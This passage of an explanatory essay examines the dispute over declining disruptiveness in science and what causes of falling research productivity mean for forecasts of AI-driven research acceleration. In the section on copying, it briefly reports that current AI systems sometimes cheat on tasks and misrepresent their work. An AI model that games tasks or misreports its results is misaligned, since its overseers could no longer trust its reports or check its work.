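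James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because its model replaced earlier proposals such as Linus Pauling's triple helix. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham used established theorems to develop a way of calculating electronic structure, and it scores −0.22. Both papers contributed to Nobel Prizes. A low score therefore doesn't mean a paper is unimportant, and a falling average would not by itself mean scientists were making fewer important discoveries.

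### The reported decline

In 2023, *Nature* published an analysis of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents by Funk, Michael Park and Erin Leahey. Average scores had fallen by about 80% to 100%, depending on the field. An earlier version, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2021), gives the fields with the smallest and largest percentage falls:

| Field | First average | Average in 2010 | Fall |
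|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, social sciences | 0.52 (1945) | 0.04 | 91.9% |
| Papers, physical sciences | 0.36 (1945) | 0.00 | 100% |
| Patents, computers and communications | 0.30 (1980) | 0.06 | 78.7% |
| Patents, drugs and medical | 0.38 (1980) | 0.03 | 91.5% |

Scores fell fastest in the early years, and for patents they began to level off between 2000 and 2005.

Park and colleagues also looked for signs of declining disruptiveness in the wording of titles. They expected disruptive work to introduce new words, so they divided the number of different words in each year's titles by the total number of words. For papers, this ratio fell by 76.5% to 88% between 1945 and 2010. Verbs such as "produce", "form" and "make" gave way to verbs such as "improve", "enhance" and "use".

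The change in verbs is suggestive, but the word ratio is weak evidence. Each extra title adds to the total word count, but most of its words have already appeared in other titles. The ratio therefore tends to fall when a field publishes more, even if its authors are as inventive as before.

Although the average score fell, the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant. If a field grows from 10,000 papers a year to 160,000 while the number of highly disruptive ones stays at 100, their share drops from 1% to about 0.06%. Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern in the growth figures, where a rapidly growing number of researchers produced roughly steady results. The decline in the average score is therefore not a sign that breakthroughs are about to stop.

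### The case that missing references caused the decline

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) report in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that a bug in the plotting software had removed every work with a score of exactly 1 from the study's charts of how scores were distributed. The calculations still included these 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents. When the researchers left them out of the calculations, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

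Most of these works had no recorded references. Holst and his co-authors checked the original documents for random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that scored 1 and had no recorded references. They found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. The share of works with missing references had fallen over the decades, so they concluded that the study had mostly measured improvements in record-keeping.

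Papers that score 1 have a large effect on the average because nearly all other papers score close to zero. They make up only 4.3% of the papers in Web of Science, the original study's main database, but add 0.043 to the average. Park, Leahey and Funk put that average at 0.040, so all the other papers together must average slightly less than zero. The average for patents depends much less on perfect scores. The 4.9% of patents that score 1 contribute 0.049 to an average of 0.123.

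Removing every perfect score is a crude test, because it also removes any work that really was that disruptive. Holst and colleagues therefore ran a second test that kept these works. They added an adjustment for having no recorded references to the original study's statistical model, which already adjusted for changes in citation habits. The estimated fall shrank from 0.16 to 0.04 for papers in SciSciNet, a free database, between 1944 and 2011, and from 0.37 to 0.16 for patents between 1980 and 2010. By the critics' own estimates, about a quarter of the decline remained for papers and more than two fifths for patents.

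They also repeated a simulation from the original study that shuffles citations at random but keeps each work's number of references and citations. The shuffled citations contain no information about which discoveries replaced which, yet the average score fell almost exactly as it did in the real data.

### The reply

*Nature* published the critique on 12 August 2026, together with a reply by the original authors. In a preprint of that reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025), they applied the critics' model to their own data and found that scores still fell by 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents.

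They call this decline of 0.082 large. It nearly equals the gap between the average paper (0.040) and the average Nobel-winning paper (0.131), and a rise of the same size would lift a middle-ranked paper above 93% of all papers. But these comparisons look impressive partly because scores cluster tightly around zero. The first could equally mean that the index barely separates Nobel-winning work from ordinary work. Without any adjustment, the average for the physical sciences alone fell by 0.36, more than four times the decline that remains after adjustment.

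Park, Leahey and Funk also stress that the remaining decline is statistically significant, and that the critics' own results show this. They are right, but with tens of millions of papers even a tiny change would be statistically significant. The two sides disagree about whether the remaining decline is big enough to matter.

The reply's criticism of the critics' data source, SciSciNet, is more damaging. The share of works without references is almost three times as high in SciSciNet as in Web of Science, and many of these works are not research. Park and colleagues counted at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries, corrections and similar items, along with 456 *For Dummies* guides and several *Curious George* picture books. Such material fell from 40% of the sample in 1945 to 8% in 2010. Works without references could therefore have become rarer because non-research items made up less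 of the database, rather than because its records improved.

They also looked up the critics' sample of 100 papers in Web of Science, which contained 48 of them. Of those, 45 had their references properly recorded, and the original study had excluded the other three for different reasons. So the finding that 93 of the 100 papers had references is strong evidence of errors in SciSciNet but weak evidence of errors in the original study. A better check would randomly sample papers that score 1 in Web of Science.

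This defence doesn't work as well for patents, because the critics used the same patent data as the original study. It also doesn't account for the result of the critics' simplest test. When they removed the perfect scores from the Web of Science data, the decline for papers nearly vanished there too. The original authors respond that they deliberately included works without references. Some famous papers have none, such as Dennis Gabor's paper introducing holography, and leaving out all such works would remove some of the most original research.

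The reply argues that shuffling citations in the simulation leaves group R mostly unchanged, so scores from real and shuffled data are bound to follow similar paths. When Park, Leahey and Funk dropped R from the formula, scores fell in the real data but stayed flat in the shuffled data. But that contrast was almost guaranteed, because after shuffling, hardly any paper cites both another paper and its references, which keeps the simplified score close to 1 in every year. The reply's argument also implies that growth in R can lower the ordinary CD index without any change in which works authors cite together.

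### What each side concedes

The original authors accept that the plotting bug affected two of their charts, but point out that their calculations used the complete data. The critics have softened their claim, at least in print. The title of their 2024 preprint called data errors "the hidden drivers" of the decline, whereas the *Nature* version says they "can partially drive" it. Vincent Ginis, who led the critics' research, still maintains in a VUB press release that "almost the entire decline" disappears after correction, but adds that this does not show science is becoming more groundbreaking.

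Funk told INSEAD, the business school where Park works, that the interesting question now is why disruptiveness is declining, not whether it is. The critics disagree. Curry and Waltman, who study research on science itself, note in *Disruption eruption* (2026) that the critics have posted a further response on GitHub. According to The Economist, Holst says that his team reconstructed the original Web of Science analysis and that the critique holds there too. Funk says they did it improperly.

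Outsiders can't easily settle this point because the original authors were not allowed to share the records from Web of Science, a commercial database. Curry and Waltman see this as a reason for researchers to use open data. They also criticise *Nature* for taking three years to publish the exchange while policymakers continued to cite the original study. *Meta Morsels 3* (Curry, 2026), written in October, reports that the two sides have not fully resolved the dispute but may be approaching a compromise.

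Missing or absent references probably explain most of the original decline for papers and much of it for patents. A smaller decline remains after both sides adjust for these references, but it may have a separate mechanical cause.

### Citation inflation

Authors cite more works than they used to, partly because there are more works to cite. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that longer reference lists lower CD scores even if research has not changed.

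Suppose the earlier paper, with three references and a score of 0.2, had listed 30 references, as modern papers often do. Six later papers still cite it, but two of the four that cited it alone now also cite one of the extra references, so F is two and B is four. The number of papers that cite only the references might grow from 4 to 34. The score would then be (2 − 4) / 40, or −0.05, which changes the paper from disruptive to consolidating even though it is no less original.

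Petersen and his co-authors analysed 7.8 million papers published between 1995 and 2015. After they adjusted for such changes, the remaining trends were "at the level of noise". The Economist reports that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

There are two good objections to this result. The period studied begins after most of the decline had happened. The analysis left out papers with fewer than ten references or more than 1,000 citations, which may have removed some of the most disruptive work. The result is therefore better evidence about recent decades than about the steep fall before 1980.

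The 2023 study adjusted for longer reference lists and still found a decline. But Holst and colleagues found that works scoring 1 had much the same effect on the adjusted scores. Missing references raise the scores of old papers and longer lists lower the scores of new ones, so the two effects add up. A study that corrects for only one can still find a decline caused by the other.

Patents have a related problem. The 2024 preprint of *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* describes work by Macher and co-authors, who found that many patent citations were missing at the beginning and end of the original study's data. Those data start in 1976, so if they leave out references to older patents, a patent from 1980 loses most of its references and looks more disruptive than it was. After correcting for the missing citations, they found that disruption had increased in several areas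 central to the growth of information technology.

### Does the index measure innovation?

Even with perfect records, the CD index might not measure how disruptive a paper is. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper needs very few citations to look disruptive. If only three later papers enter the calculation, two that cite the paper but none of its references and one that cites both, the paper scores (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33.

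They were responding to a 2026 article in *Science* that used the index to argue that older scientists are less likely to overturn established ideas. The article compared countries by the share of their papers with a positive score. In its data, Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%) rank highest, while India is 26th and China 66th. The ten highest-ranking countries averaged about 2,600 authors each, and the ten lowest about 40,000.

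Larrègue and Gingras suggest that researchers in small or underfunded research systems have different citation habits, perhaps because they cite local work instead of international work. Poor coverage of local journals could have the same effect, since missing references raise scores. This is strong evidence against using the index to rank countries, but weaker evidence against using it to follow one field over time, where many of these differences would stay the same. Citation habits and database coverage do change over time, though, which is why the arguments about missing references and longer reference lists matter.

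Some kinds of paper score highly without replacing anything. The blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) summarises an argument by Jens Newig and 13 co-authors, who list four of them:

- papers that give an old idea a new name
- famous papers that authors cite for prestige rather than because they used them
- papers that leave out earlier work they should have cited
- reviews that summarise a field so well that later authors cite the review instead of the original studies

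A good review draws existing knowledge together, which is almost the opposite of disruption. Newig and his co-authors think such cases help explain why the social sciences score highest. They see these fields as fragmented, with researchers often unaware of one another's work or ignoring it. They did not measure how common the four kinds are, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

The index contains some information, since Nobel-winning papers score higher on average than ordinary ones. But much important research consolidates earlier work. Newig and his co-authors cite a survey of 761 major breakthroughs, which found that virtually all developed cumulatively. If most breakthroughs build on earlier work, scientists could make more of them while the average score fell.

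### The inventory of 105 studies

Defenders of the finding that disruptiveness has declined argue that it no longer depends on one study. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, list 105 studies with evidence on the trend, the large majority of which found a decline. The five authors include Park, Leahey and Funk, who are themselves parties to the dispute.

The inventory drew on 1,587 works that cited four well-known articles about disruption, two of them co-written by Funk, plus others added by hand. Each study had to contain original data on change over time, and either use an established disruption index or explicitly examine trends in "disruption". The inventory includes studies that found no change or an increase. But because the search started from articles about disruption, it will tend to miss work by people who never adopted the idea. It also leaves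 out research on related topics such as novelty and breakthroughs, including the rising counts of breakthrough patents.

In its press release, INSEAD calls these "more than 100 independent studies", which overstates their independence. The list includes Park, Leahey and Funk's own reply to their critics. At least 20 of the studies use one database, Microsoft Academic Graph, and seven more use SciSciNet, which derives from it. Studies that apply similar formulas to similar records can repeat the same error. Park, Leahey and Funk also say in their reply that SciSciNet has severe quality problems. If they are right, the studies that use it add less support for the decline than their number suggests.

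Studies that use no citations are therefore more valuable. Wu and colleagues point to about ten that rely at least partly on other evidence, all of which report declines:

| Evidence | Examples | What it can show about research |
|---|---|---|
| Text of patents | Bowen and co-authors found that the average disruptive potential of US patents had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010 | The closest to a direct check, since it measures inventions without citations |
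| Displacement of firms | Bessen and co-authors, and Peters and Walsh, found that firms displace one another less often | Mostly about competition, which can weaken for reasons unrelated to research |
| Product features | He and Lee compared 4,114 car models from 2014 to 2023, and Jeong and Lee compared 12,554 mobile products | Limited, because a company's first products naturally have the fewest predecessors to resemble |
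| Music and art | Falcão and co-authors studied Brazilian forró music, and Shinichi and Matsui studied Japanese woodblock prints | Very little about science or technology |

The patent text is the best of this evidence, and it makes it unlikely that faulty citation records explain the whole decline, at least for patents. But the average patent could become less disruptive while the number of important patents rose, if companies also patented many more minor inventions. The evidence on patents and growth showed that companies had reasons to do so.

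The inventory also contains exceptions, with studies finding rising disruption in fetal surgery, in AI research after 2014 and, after 2010, in economics papers that use machine learning. Wu and colleagues argue that an error in the method would not produce such a sensible pattern, with increases in young and fast-changing fields. This is a reasonable argument against an error that affects every field equally. But longer reference lists and a growing literature would also distort the measure less in a young field, because it has less earlier work to cite. The pattern isn't consistent even within AI, where a 2026 study of patents found that disruption had declined for two decades in nearly every subcategory.

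### What could cause a real decline

Even if some of the decline is real, the citation data do not identify its cause. Depletion would lower scores because fewer discoveries would remain that could replace existing ideas. Growing complexity would lower them because each new result would depend on more of the earlier theory, which later papers would also have to cite. Career incentives could push scientists towards safe extensions of popular work. The large number of papers could also lower scores if, as Chu and Evans argue, researchers in crowded fields keep citing the same famous papers.

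Park, Leahey and Funk doubted that depletion of easy discoveries was responsible, because scores fell at similar rates in different fields and it seems unlikely that every field would run out at the same pace. The similarity is evidence against depletion as the only cause. But a problem with the records would explain it just as well, since better databases and longer reference lists affect every field at once.

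They instead favoured the explanation that scientists and inventors now draw on a narrower range of earlier work. Authors cite a less varied set of papers, cite themselves more and rely on older work, and all three habits are associated with lower scores. The knowledge burden could cause this, because people who cannot keep up with their field may fall back on what they already know. However, part of the link between these habits and lower scores may be arithmetic. A paper that cites a very famous work has a huge group R, because thousands of other papers also cite that work, and this pulls a positive score towards zero however original the paper is.

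Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) tested the knowledge burden directly and found that as the number of earlier works in a field grew, patents became less disruptive but papers became more so. If the burden were the main cause of the decline in both, both should have become less disruptive as earlier work accumulated.

An increase in minor papers is unlikely to be the only reason average disruption scores fell, because scores also fell among papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, and among Nobel-winning discoveries. If journals now publish far more minor papers, the average would fall even if discovery were no harder, but the best research should be as disruptive as ever. Longer reference lists, however, would affect the scores of the best papers as well.

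A falling disruption score can be weak evidence about progress, as in surgery. *Surgery research is becoming less disruptive* (2026), from the surgeons' newsletter STITCHES, describes an analysis of 2.4 million surgery papers. The average score fell from 0.0049 in the 1970s to −0.0017 in the 2010s, even though the papers combined ideas more creatively than before. The analysis did not measure patient outcomes. If surgeons spent those decades refining operations that already worked, the score could have fallen while more of their patients survived.

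## Which causes would remain when AI does the research

Growth figures, patents and citations have not established why research productivity fell. The cause matters for forecasts about AI because only some of the proposed causes would still apply if AI systems did the research. Some of these causes lie in the subject being studied, some in human researchers, and some in the society around them.

| Cause | Where it comes from | If AI systems do the research |
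|---|---|---|
| Depletion | The subject | Remains, although AI may find things that people missed |
| Object complexity | The subject | Remains, although AI may work through more cases |
| Knowledge burden | Human researchers | Mostly goes, because developers can copy a trained model |
| Lower average ability | Human researchers | Goes, because every copy is equally able |
| Duplication | Any large workforce | Could get better or worse |
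| Career incentives and grant-writing | Research institutions | Mostly go |
| Trials, regulation and review | Society | Remain |
| Weaker pass-through | Markets | Remains |

### What copying changes

Universities have to teach every new scientist from the beginning, but a developer can train an AI model once and then run as many copies as its computers allow. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large such a workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On research tasks lasting up to eight hours, models produce about 500,000 tokens each. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and they assume that a model as good as a human expert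 would cost no more to run than current ones.

Training is still expensive, and the largest runs can take three months or more. Developers also have to update their models as knowledge grows. But the amount of training does not rise with the number of copies, whereas 20 million human researchers must each be educated. By the earlier rough calculation, the knowledge burden explains at most about two fifths of the yearly fall in US research productivity. Copying could therefore remove a substantial part of the decline, but probably not most of it.

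Copying would also end the dilution of ability that Ekerdt and Wu describe, since the millionth copy is as able as the first. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and finds this implausible. By the same reasoning, a huge number of mediocre AI models might never match one excellent model.

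Duplication is harder to predict. In the earlier example of a field with 100 open problems, 20 researchers who choose at random solve about 18. Twenty copies of one model might all choose the same problem and solve only one. If a coordinator gave each copy a different problem, they would solve 20. A company can coordinate its own copies more easily than rival laboratories can coordinate with each other, but copies of the same model probably share blind spots. Past values of the duplication parameter λ come from human researchers, so they are a poor guide to which effect would be stronger.

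An AI model does not need tenure, so a company can assign it to a project that is unlikely to succeed without risking anyone's career. However, developers train models to score well on tests, which creates other incentives. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. If people have to check the results, that becomes a new form of institutional drag.

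### What AI would not escape

Depletion affects human and AI researchers alike. AI research has already used up some of its easy gains, which developers can discover only once. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

AI may still find things that people overlooked, because it searches differently. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on Gwern.net, notes that neural networks often reach solutions no human would have found. In Kortum's model, this would be like drawing from a new distribution. Many early draws might beat the best human ideas, but new records would then become rarer, just as they did for people. AI would lower the difficulty parameter β only if exceptionally good ideas were more common in the new distribution. Otherwise, difficulty would rise as before after an initial burst of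 progress.

Object complexity also remains, because a cell has as many interacting proteins for an AI system as for a biologist. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that two searchers can face the same limit and still perform very differently. It responds to critics who conclude that AI cannot get far ahead of people because many problems become much harder as they grow. In the search for the shortest route through a set of cities, for example, the largest case that the essay lists as solved exactly has 85,900 cities, but a route within 0.05% of the shortest is known for a case with about 1.9 million. An AI system that accepted approximate answers and had more computing power could go well beyond what people can do.

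That helps most where a computer can do the whole search. Understanding a brain circuit also requires measuring it. Chan and colleagues list experiments, supply chains for specialised materials, and regulation among the reasons even superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technology. A trial that follows patients for five years would take just as long if AI had designed the drug. AI could still make drug research more productive by better predicting which drugs will work, so companies run fewer failed trials.

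Faster discovery may not speed up growth in the wider economy either. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help AI systems improve AI, from "broad" ones, which are useful elsewhere. (Tom Cunningham is not the Cunningham who studied gift authorship.) AI systems might become far better at tasks that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, while progress on other work stayed slow. Progress in software would then accelerate without a similar acceleration in economic growth.

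### The feedback condition

Research on AI can enlarge the research workforce. If developers halve the computing power a model needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Economists therefore ask what would happen if AI did all the research and research effort grew in proportion to A, here the efficiency of AI software.

In the idea production function, research effort is qS. Replacing it with kA, where k is a constant, gives:

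Ȧ/A = δ (kA)^λ A^(−β) = δ k^λ A^(λ−β)

When A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while rising difficulty divides it by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β (λ/β > 1). If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant, and if β is greater, progress continues at a falling percentage rate.

The table applies this condition to the three illustrative splits of the US decline and to Bloom and colleagues' estimate for chips.

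| Case | λ | β | λ/β | Growth rate each time A doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US decline, difficulty only | 1 | 3.4 | 0.3 | Falls by 81% |
| US decline, mixed causes | 0.75 | 1.4 | 0.5 | Falls by 36% |
| US decline, no difficulty | 0.75 | 0 | No upper limit | Rises by 68% |
| Computer chips | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | Rises by 74% |

All three splits fit the same history, but one implies accelerating growth and the other two imply a slowdown. Chips easily meet the condition even though their research productivity fell faster than the whole economy's. A steep fall in research productivity is therefore not, by itself, evidence that self-improving AI would slow down.

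The condition also requires a measure of progress, A, that rises in proportion to research effort. Counting transistors is roughly right for chips if twice as many transistors can run twice as many AI researchers. Measuring how useful a chip is to its buyer would give a much higher β, but research effort would then grow faster than A, so comparing λ with β would be a mistake.

Total factor productivity has no such fixed relation to the number of AI researchers. The effect of doubling productivity on that number would depend on how much of the extra output people spent on computers and how cheap computers became. The values for the US economy therefore illustrate the condition but are not a forecast of the effect of automating AI research.

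There are other reasons not to apply economy-wide estimates to AI. As the estimates for chips and crops showed, the difficulty parameter varies greatly between fields. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, add that economists developed the equation for an economy in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Automation could multiply research effort many times in a few years. The equation has no limit on how much work researchers can do at once, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes.

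### Estimates for AI software

Researchers can estimate λ/β without knowing λ or β separately. When growth is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. Economists call this ratio the returns to research, and it is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles.

Tadepalli combines four estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task has fallen. On average, efficiency doubled about 1.33 times a year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies doubled about 1.24 times a year, so the ratio is 1.07. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by the number of published papers instead. Other estimates come from Ege Erdil and co-authors, who studied chess programs in 2024, from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in 2025, and from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

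| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Leading AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | Not given | 1–4 |
| Erdil and co-authors | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

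Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. The data also have serious gaps. Ho and Whitfill point out that a count of language papers misses ideas from other fields. For example, the design of modern language models drew heavily on computer vision research. Counts based on AI companies miss academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise the ratio.

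Other errors work in the opposite direction. AI companies' computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some software improvements, including the design behind current language models, bring large gains only on big computers. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress the estimates attribute to researchers may have depended on extra chips. In addition, most of the estimates measure the computing power needed to train a model, but the number of copies a company can run depends on the computing power needed to run each one. Tadepalli's main source does cover use, but only for a small number of models over a short period.

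A ratio above 1 does not show how fast progress would accelerate. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Halving λ to 0.70 and β to about 0.51 leaves their ratio unchanged, but progress would then take about 32 months to become ten times as fast. The data used to estimate the ratio constrain λ and β individually much less, so forecasts of speed are less reliable than forecasts of direction.

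### Tasks that AI cannot speed up

The calculations so far assume that research increases in proportion to the number of AI researchers. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explained why this assumption can fail. Research consists of many tasks that depend on one another, so the slow ones hold back the rest.

Suppose a project takes 90 days of programming and analysis and 10 days of work that only people can do. If AI reduces the 90 days to almost nothing, the project takes about 10 days and research becomes about ten times as fast. Further improvements in programming and analysis then make little difference. Aghion, Jones and Jones therefore emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

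Tadepalli shows that progress can keep getting faster without AI automating every task, as long as the part left to people shrinks fast enough. In the example, this would happen if the remaining 10 days fell to 5, then to 2.5, and so on. To estimate how fast that part is shrinking, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days. Given how METR's tasks vary in length, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people.

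After removing the part of this progress that came from extra computing power, Tadepalli finds that automation is advancing about 3.5 times as fast as acceleration requires, with a range of 0.6 to 8.2. Efficiency is the more likely obstacle, with a ratio of 1.07. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this is not a 49% chance of acceleration, because the figure depends on which values the simulations included. The method also treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard, but deciding which experiment is worth running may take an expert ten minutes and still be difficult to automate.

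Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of research spending at AI companies. If it accounts for the same share of research effort, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips raises effort by only about 26%. That would cut the effective ratio to a third of the original, lowering the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and putting all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1.

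If researchers substitute less easily for computing power, even an unlimited number of them could speed up software progress only to a ceiling. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through one formula in which that ceiling is about 30 times the current pace, so what now takes a year would take about 12 days. A bottleneck that prevents runaway growth could therefore still allow an enormous change.

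This bottleneck is less severe if small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues report that, based on the limited data available, progress could not accelerate through software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They do not know whether experiments have to grow that much, since researchers can already draw some conclusions from very small models. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

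Time can be a bottleneck too. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines how long it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor, which is one cycle of the feedback loop. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, efficiency doubles in 4.5 months, then 3.4, then 2.6, and so on. If this pattern never ended, efficiency would become infinite in less than 19 months. But if training and testing a new system took at least a month, no doubling could be shorter than that. From the seventh doubling onwards, each would take a month, and growth would settle at a very fast but constant rate.

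Ord also notes that these equations describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. If AI systems became more intelligent as well as more numerous, they might progress faster than the equations predict.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the feedback is already strong enough for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests of AI models. They calculate that each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest a gain of about 9% since coding agents appeared. The feedback therefore seems too weak so far, although Cunningham and colleagues say it has been getting stronger. Their estimate is rough, and engineers can misjudge how much a tool helps them.

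### Whether diminishing returns restrain self-improving AI

The philosopher David Thorstad uses the decline in research productivity as one of several reasons to doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself far beyond human intelligence. He cites the 18-fold fall in chip research productivity and expects AI researchers to face diminishing returns as well (outlined in Harris 2024, *Summary*).

The chip data do not support this conclusion well, because chips easily meet the feedback condition. Research effort rose only 18-fold while the number of transistors on a chip rose millions of times. If effort had grown in proportion to transistor count, progress would have accelerated.

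Thorstad's better argument is that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, so more efficient AI software might similarly do little to make an AI system more intelligent. This casts doubt on forecasts of rapidly rising intelligence, but less on forecasts of a growing AI workforce, since more efficient software still lets the same hardware run more copies.

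In a discussion of the summary, the AI forecaster Jaime Sevilla replied that standard growth models predict accelerating growth even with strong diminishing returns, as long as AI can do most useful work and extra output can pay for more AI. Thorstad answered that the paper presents diminishing returns as one reason for doubt, not a decisive one, and that the other side needs strong evidence.

Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, makes the stronger claim that a self-improving AI's progress would fall towards zero. Chollet, an AI researcher, simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one at a time and chose the most valuable discoveries they could make with limited effort. On average, the first made discoveries worth 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246.

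Chollet concluded that the value of discoveries falls exponentially and applied this to an AI that uses each discovery to speed up its own research. Because the value falls so quickly, the total approaches a ceiling, and so does the AI's speed. Near that ceiling, each new discovery takes about as long to make as the last but is worth less. Exponentially growing computing power could keep the AI's progress steady but would not necessarily accelerate it.

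This result follows largely from the assumption that there is a fixed pool of discoveries, which any searcher, however fast, must eventually exhaust. The simulation is also weak evidence of an exponential fall, which would mean the same percentage drop each time. The second researcher achieved 61% less than the first, but the third achieved only 21% less than the second. Chollet accepts that progress could be exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make.

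Davidson and Eth argue that the returns to AI software research may be high enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that software improvements alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60%, and the chance that they will compress more than ten years into less than one at only about 20%. These are personal judgements, and Ho and Whitfill's adjustment for computing power would undermine them if it is right.

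The two sides agree about the very long run. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson and Eth, say that the ratio must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits. The dispute is about how much progress is possible before then. Neither Chollet's simulation nor the decline in research productivity shows how much, and current estimates of λ/β describe only recent progress.

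Progress could also be rapid with a ratio below 1, because companies could keep adding chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take at least a 600-fold increase in research effort. In its conservative scenario, which starts when AI reaches human level, effort grows about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade. That would be ample even if research became much harder, provided that laboratories, factories and regulators could keep up.

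The feedback can also run through chips and revenue, since AI systems may design better chips and companies may use their profits to buy more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that better software alone could sustain acceleration, 65% for better chip technology alone and 80% for greater chip production alone. In a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth becomes explosive within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. But feedback through chip production would be slower than feedback through software, because factories take years to build.

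### When a forecast needs the cause

Someone who wants to know only whether progress would accelerate may not need to separate the causes. If AI systems do the same research as people, face the same obstacles and have enough computing power, the ratio λ/β is enough to answer that question. Depletion and object complexity would both remain, so it does not matter which of them makes β high. Errors that change λ and β in the same proportion do not matter either.

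The cause matters if AI removes part of the decline. In the split with mixed causes, difficulty accounts for 2.1 percentage points of the yearly fall, and β is 1.4. If one of those points came from the knowledge burden and copying removed it, β would drop to about 0.73, just below the λ of 0.75, and the predicted slowdown would become a very slight acceleration.

A fall in researchers' average ability can change the answer in the same way. In Ekerdt and Wu's example for the US economy, λ/β is 0.58 without their correction for ability and 1.08 with it. If AI research effort grew in proportion to TFP, the first figure would imply slowing growth and the second accelerating growth. The correction may matter for AI companies too, because rapid hiring could have lowered the average ability of their staff. If average ability fell by 10% a year, Tadepalli's ratio would rise from 1.07 to about 1.22.

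The cause matters even more for a forecast about medicine. If drug research slowed mainly because laboratory tests are bad at predicting how drugs will work in patients, AI could help by improving those tests. If it slowed because regulators demanded longer trials, a larger AI workforce would produce more drug candidates waiting for the same trials.

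## What AI-run research has shown so far

In 2026, AI systems solved research problems that people had failed to solve for decades. These results can help test explanations for the fall in research productivity. If a field stalled because people lacked time, knowledge or the right approach, AI may make progress in it, but AI should get no further than people did if nothing better is left to find.

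### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers. With the method taught in school, multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it in about n^2.81 steps by sharing work between parts of the answer. Mathematicians have tried to lower that power ever since. They call the lowest power any method can approach the exponent of matrix multiplication. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer alone contains n² numbers.

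| Year | Best exponent | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | |
| 1969 | 2.81 | 0.19 |
| 1990 | 2.376 | 0.43 |
| 2024 | 2.371 | 0.005 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 0.12 |

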